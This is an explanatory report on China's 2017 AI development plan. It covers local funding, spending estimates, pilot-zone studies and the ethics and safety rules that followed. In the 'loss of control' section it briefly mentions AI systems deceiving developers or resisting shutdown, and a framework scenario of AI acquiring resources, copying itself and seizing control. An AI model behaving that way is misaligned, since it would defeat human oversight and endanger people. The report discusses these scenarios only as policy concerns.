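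- **Nanjing** offered cash. One of its development zones put 8 billion yuan into a venture capital fund and promised 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there, according to MacroPolo.
- **Beijing** is building computing capacity. It more than doubled the city's total in 2025, to 60,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS), and plans a national base for testing AI applications.

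Anhui's approach has the advantage of starting with a customer. A subsidy for moving to Nanjing may only draw a company from another Chinese city, which helps Nanjing but adds little to China's AI industry.

The city of Beijing wants its AI industry to exceed 550 billion yuan in 2026, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). The city reported a core industry of nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, so the target implies growth of about 25% a year if both figures cover the same things. They may not, because the new target is for the "AI industry", which is not defined or described as "core".

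The city's figures are also hard to reconcile with the national ones. Beijing claimed half of the national industry in 2024. If it still had half in 2026, a local industry of 550 billion yuan would imply a national one of 1.1 trillion, less than the 1.2 trillion that MIIT reported for 2025. Either Beijing's share is falling or the two governments count differently. Adding up provincial figures could also overstate the national industry, because if a Beijing company earns money through a branch in Guangdong, both places might count the same sales.

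All 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland include AI in their five-year plans for 2026–30. According to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), 27 plan to build high-quality datasets and 23 want to expand or improve computing infrastructure. Some have chosen a specialty, such as Ningxia with data on its wine industry, but the plans have much in common. An official at the national planning agency warned the provinces against "disorderly competition and blind expansion".

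### How much public money

China does not publish its total spending on AI. CSET estimated, with very low confidence, that public spending on AI research and development in 2018 was $2.0–8.4 billion. It was more confident that this spending was below the tens of billions that some American commentators had claimed.

Its researchers began with the Finance Ministry's figures for public R&D and estimated what share went to AI:

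| Type of research | Total, billion yuan | Estimated AI share | AI spending, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied and experimental | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |

CSET based its estimate of AI's share of basic research on grants by the National Natural Science Foundation. For applied work, it examined 594 sub-projects in a large state research programme. Only 22 clearly involved AI, but 85 did under a looser test that included robots and "smart" systems. CSET had to assume that each sub-project in a programme received the same amount of money and that other programmes had a similar AI share.

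The defence figure is even less reliable. The Finance Ministry left some science spending unexplained, and CSET treated it as possibly military. CSET then assumed that 60% of this spending was for R&D and that AI's share of that R&D was roughly the same as in civilian R&D. The amount guessed this way makes up about a third of the upper estimate.

CSET left out government guidance funds, which invest public and private money in companies, because most of that money does not pay for research. The funds' announcements can also be misleading. In a separate estimate, CSET identified 48 funds that might invest in AI and that together aimed to raise $628 billion. It assumed that they had raised at most a third of this, would invest a fifth of that in a year, and would put only a small part into AI. This gave an estimate of $2–8 billion for AI in 2018, at most about 1% of the fundraising goal, and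 CSET suspected that the real amount was lower.

Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund. A 2020 Institute for Defense Analyses report, cited by Nesta, found that the announcement was neither an annual budget nor an actual outlay and did not focus on R&D, although commentators compared the figure with annual American research budgets.

These estimates also leave out ordinary purchases, such as the 2.75 million yuan that MacroPolo suggests a Beijing district police branch might spend on software to track people. Total public support for AI was therefore larger than R&D spending, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. Newer policies make the total even harder to calculate. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and AI models, so some support will take the form of discounts.

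### Did the plan cause the progress?

Dozens of local policies appeared within 18 months of the AIDP, which suggests central direction. Ministries also used the plan's goals to choose projects, pilot cities and university courses. Nesta compares the AIDP to the lead goose in a flock. Without the plan, poorer provinces with few AI companies would probably have done less.

Some of the most successful places, including Hangzhou and Hefei, which Nesta studied in detail, had AI policies before the national plan. Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek were also already strong companies when the Ministry of Science and Technology gave them platforms in 2017. Government support may have helped these cities and companies grow further.

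Researchers have tried to measure the policy's effect by comparing pilot zones with other cities. They subtract the change in the other cities from the change in the pilot cities. The difference is the policy's effect, provided both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

In *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied this method to MIIT's zones, using data on 283 cities from 2012 to 2023. They found that pilot status raised a patent-based innovation index by 2.19 standard deviations, a very large effect. One of their alternative methods gives 0.75, apparently on the same scale.

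Their city figures are a reason for doubt. In eight of the nine pilot cities they list, the index grew more slowly in 2023 than in 2018, before any of the zones existed. Han and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the pandemic, but it affected the other cities too. Size may explain much of the result. Beijing starts so far ahead that it gains many more index points than a small city even when both grow by the same percentage, and that widening gap could look like an effect of the policy.

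Luo and Wu (2026), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?*, found a more believable effect from MOST's zones, a gain of at least 5.84% in an index of "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth driven by advanced technology. The index combines workers, technology, data and other factors, so the result depends partly on how they weighted each one.

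All such studies are prone to selection bias because ministries gave pilot status to many of China's richest and most innovative cities. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* tries to correct for this by comparing cities only within provinces that have a pilot city, and still finds that the policy increased entrepreneurship. This comparison is fairer, but even within Guangdong, Shenzhen is very different from most other cities. Researchers have also linked pilot status to a lower risk of stock-price crashes. Because the policy appears to improve so many different outcomes, some of the improvement is probably due to the cities themselves.

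Because the AIDP applied to every city in the comparison, these studies can only show what pilot status added, not the effect of the plan as a whole. Luo and Wu found larger gains from pilot status in cities with freer markets and stronger technology, and Han and colleagues found smaller gains where government spending made up more of the local economy. Both results fit the view that the state sped up AI development mainly where capable companies were already at work.

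## What the plan says about ethics, law and safety, and what followed

The AIDP sets a governance goal for each of its three target dates. By 2020, China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". By 2025, it was to have the beginnings of a full system of laws and norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks. By 2030, the system was to be more complete. Words like "initial" and "some" make the first two goals fairly easy to meet.

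Two passages in part five explain how to get there. Together they make up only about 4% of DigiChina's English text.

### Liability and supervision

The first passage is about laws and ethical norms that "promote the development of AI", so the drafters saw law partly as a way to speed up that development. They wanted research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and information security. They also wanted a system for tracing faults and holding people accountable. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, for example, a court needs records of what the robot did and a rule on whether its maker, owner or operator pays.

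The plan calls for safety rules first for self-driving vehicles and service robots, to lay a legal foundation for their rapid use. It also calls for a code of conduct for the people who design AI products. The Chinese text refers to research and design staff (研发设计人员), although DigiChina's translation makes this look like a code for the products.

The second passage describes a two-tier supervision system, with one tier to hold designers accountable and another to oversee the use of AI. The system was to cover AI from algorithm design to use, with early warnings of security problems, systematic testing and certification. Evaluators were to consider factors including a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand its results). The passage also calls for tougher penalties for misusing data, violating privacy and breaching ethics.

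The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan names jobs as the main concern in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Elsewhere it lists violations of privacy, challenges to international norms, and effects on economic security and social stability. To address the concern about jobs, it proposes retraining workers.

### Safety, security and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. CSET's translation of the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025) explains this in a translator's note and uses both words for the same branch of AI standards. One diagram labels it "Safety and governance", and the next labels it "Security and governance".

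This matters for the 2025 goal because an *anquan* assessment could test whether a robot might crush a worker, whether a hacker could take it over, or whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden text. A country could get very good at one of these tests while neglecting the others.

The plan lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a major international problem to study, which is the closest it comes to present concerns about losing control of advanced AI. The plan does not define the term. In Marxist thought, alienation occurs when people's own creations come to dominate them, so the phrase may refer to machines escaping human control. The plan does not mention AI systems that deceive their developers or resist being shut down. It encourages research on human-machine systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but sets no special precautions for that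 research.

The AIDP raised the future risks of AI early, but later documents explain them much more fully. The 2019 governance principles call for research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI", in DigiChina's translation. The 2021 ethical norms give people the right to shut down an AI system at any time. The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework describes a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans.

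### Privacy and policing

The plan's privacy provisions are mostly general. They call for research, technical standards and penalties, but they do not specify what data a company may collect, and they place no limits on the police.

The plan is more specific about surveillance. It calls for police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or other physical features. It also calls for monitoring platforms to help with criminal investigations, counter-terrorism and community management, and for suitable neighbourhoods or cities to become demonstration areas. Its opening part describes AI as a way to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability.

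In the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, Kania noted that face recognition was already being used to track down dissidents as well as criminals, and that there were already attempts to predict crimes.

The plan does not explain how its public-security and privacy aims fit together. A camera network that recognises everyone who enters a housing estate would serve the public-security task but also record where innocent people go. In practice, the privacy provisions seem to offer more protection from companies and criminals than from the state.

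China has since adopted much stronger privacy rules. The Personal Information Protection Law, passed on 20 August 2021, includes an article on automated decisions, according to CSIS, an American think tank. But the law allows cameras and face recognition in public places where public security requires them.

### The rules that followed

| Document | Date | Issuer | Binding? | Link to the AIDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
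| Governance principles | June 2019 | Expert committee set up by MOST | No | Through MOST; similar wording |
| Ethical norms | September 2021 | The same committee | No | Stated in the text |
| Recommendation-algorithm rules | In force March 2022 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other departments | Yes | None stated |
| Synthetic-media rules | In force January 2023 | CAC and two other departments | Yes | None stated |
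| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | CAC and six other departments, including MOST | Yes | None stated |
| Science-ethics review rules | In force December 2023 | MOST and nine other departments | Yes | Through MOST |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | National cybersecurity standards committee | No | None stated |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | National legislature's Standing Committee | Yes, but general | None stated |

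MOST began with ethics, and in March 2019 it set up a committee of five academics and two company representatives, one of them from the face-recognition company Megvii. Three months later the committee published eight principles, on subjects such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. In one principle it called for "AI security assessment and management capabilities", almost the same words as the AIDP's goal for 2025.

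The committee's norms of 25 September 2021 have the clearest link to the plan, because their opening states that they implement the plan. They contain 18 specific requirements for people who manage, research, supply or use AI. But CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that the norms include no means of enforcement and no punishments.

The main binding rules came from the CAC, China's internet regulator. Eight days before the committee published its norms, the CAC and eight other departments set a goal of building a system for governing algorithms within about three years, according to CSIS.

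The recommendation-algorithm rules, translated by DigiChina, were an early result. They cover services that use algorithms to select or generate what people see online. Companies must promote "mainstream value orientations" and stop illegal content from spreading. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register the algorithm within 10 working days of launch and carry out a security assessment. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is small for a large internet company, though regulators can order a service to suspend updates.

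The rules also deal with problems beyond politics. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, and companies must protect the pay and rest of workers who get their jobs through an app. Companies also may not use shoppers' habits to charge them unfairly different prices. But regulators dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

Registration is a weak safety test because the company submits its own assessment of the algorithm, and officials must accept the filing if the paperwork is complete. Regulators can also do their own assessments, so the strength of the check depends on how often they do this and how good their tests are.

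The CAC extended this approach to synthetic media, such as faked videos, and then to generative AI. Companies must label certain AI-made content, and generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values". As before, services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment.

The science-ethics rules are closer to the AIDP's idea of supervising AI from the design stage. Institutions doing sensitive research must set up ethics committees, and outside experts must re-examine the riskiest projects. Newer rules apply this system specifically to AI. Their draft required follow-up reviews at least every 12 months, or every six months for the riskiest work, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. The final trial version came out in April 2026, after the 2025 deadline.

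Regulators have also drafted rules for some of the kinds of products that the plan promoted. The AIDP called for emotional companions for elderly people and assistants that understand users' emotional needs. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

### The goals for 2020 and 2025

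China narrowly met the 2020 goal of having initial ethical norms and regulations "in some areas". The 2019 principles count as the norms, and that same year regulators issued rules on online audio and video that dealt with fake news. Most of the important binding rules came later.

China also met most of the 2025 goal. By the end of that year it had binding rules on several kinds of AI, a system of ethics review and a published safety framework. Lawmakers had added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, but gives companies few concrete duties.

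China's ability to assess and control AI risks is harder to confirm. Companies now have to carry out assessments, and four government bodies planned more than 50 new AI standards by 2026, some on safety. But rules and standards don't show that inspectors can find a dangerous fault in an advanced model. Published test results, including examples of systems that failed and what happened to them, would be better evidence.

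Liability is the clearest gap. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng still listed dividing responsibility among those involved as a key gap in the system. He also wanted to move the requirements for registration, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-level law.

Legislation on self-driving cars has also been slow, although the AIDP made them an early priority. In August 2026 lawmakers reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would make manufacturers and importers responsible for self-driving cars' traffic violations, according to People's Daily. Each car would have to pass a test of its ability to follow traffic rules before going on the road. The AIDP had called for this kind of rule nine years earlier.

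### A general AI law

China still had no single national AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The AIDP does not explicitly require one, so the lack of one doesn't mean China missed the 2025 goal. But such a law would be an obvious way to build the "more complete" system due by 2030.

The government's plans for an AI law have changed several times. It first planned a standalone law, then moved towards legislation on AI's "healthy development", according to Chambers. In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but did not include it among the 14 draft laws it planned to submit that year, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The legislature's plan for the year included only research and drafting, with a review if circumstances allowed.

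Two officials at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, have since repeated the promise without giving a date. In July a spokesman said the agency would speed up an "AI Law", IT Home reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, together with safety standards and ethical rules for AI's whole life cycle.

Zhi defends the slow approach, arguing that narrow rules suit such varied technology better and that a general law written too early could be full of empty principles. Local governments can also try out ideas first, as the state magazine 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) suggests. Under this approach, though, companies and courts have to work with a patchwork of rules, and important questions such as liability can go unresolved for years.

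### Foresight or a response to other problems?

Triolo and Webster, in the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, called the plan's attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". The description was fair, because the drafters called for accountability, interpretability and supervision from design to use in 2017, before these became central to AI policy.

The plan also called for the creation of international AI organisations. On 6 November 2026, China's lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). This fits the plan but doesn't prove that the plan, published nine years earlier, was the reason.

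The evidence that the AIDP directly influenced China's binding rules is weaker. The plan put a science and technology leadership group in charge of promoting AI law, but most of the important rules were written by the CAC, which belongs to a sometimes competing bureaucracy. The CAC's algorithm rules are based on laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information, and do not mention the AIDP. Their strictest requirements apply to services that could influence public opinion.

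The order of the rules also suggests that controlling online content mattered more. China regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots fairly quickly. It took longer to regulate liability and self-driving cars, which the AIDP had stressed but which have little to do with online speech. However, the CAC's rules also protect workers and shoppers, and chatbots spread much faster than driverless cars, so content control doesn't fully explain the order.

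The plan probably influenced ethics most, where MOST's committee cited it directly. It also covered many of the subjects that binding regulation later addressed, but it seems to have had much less effect on who wrote those rules or which problems they tackled first.
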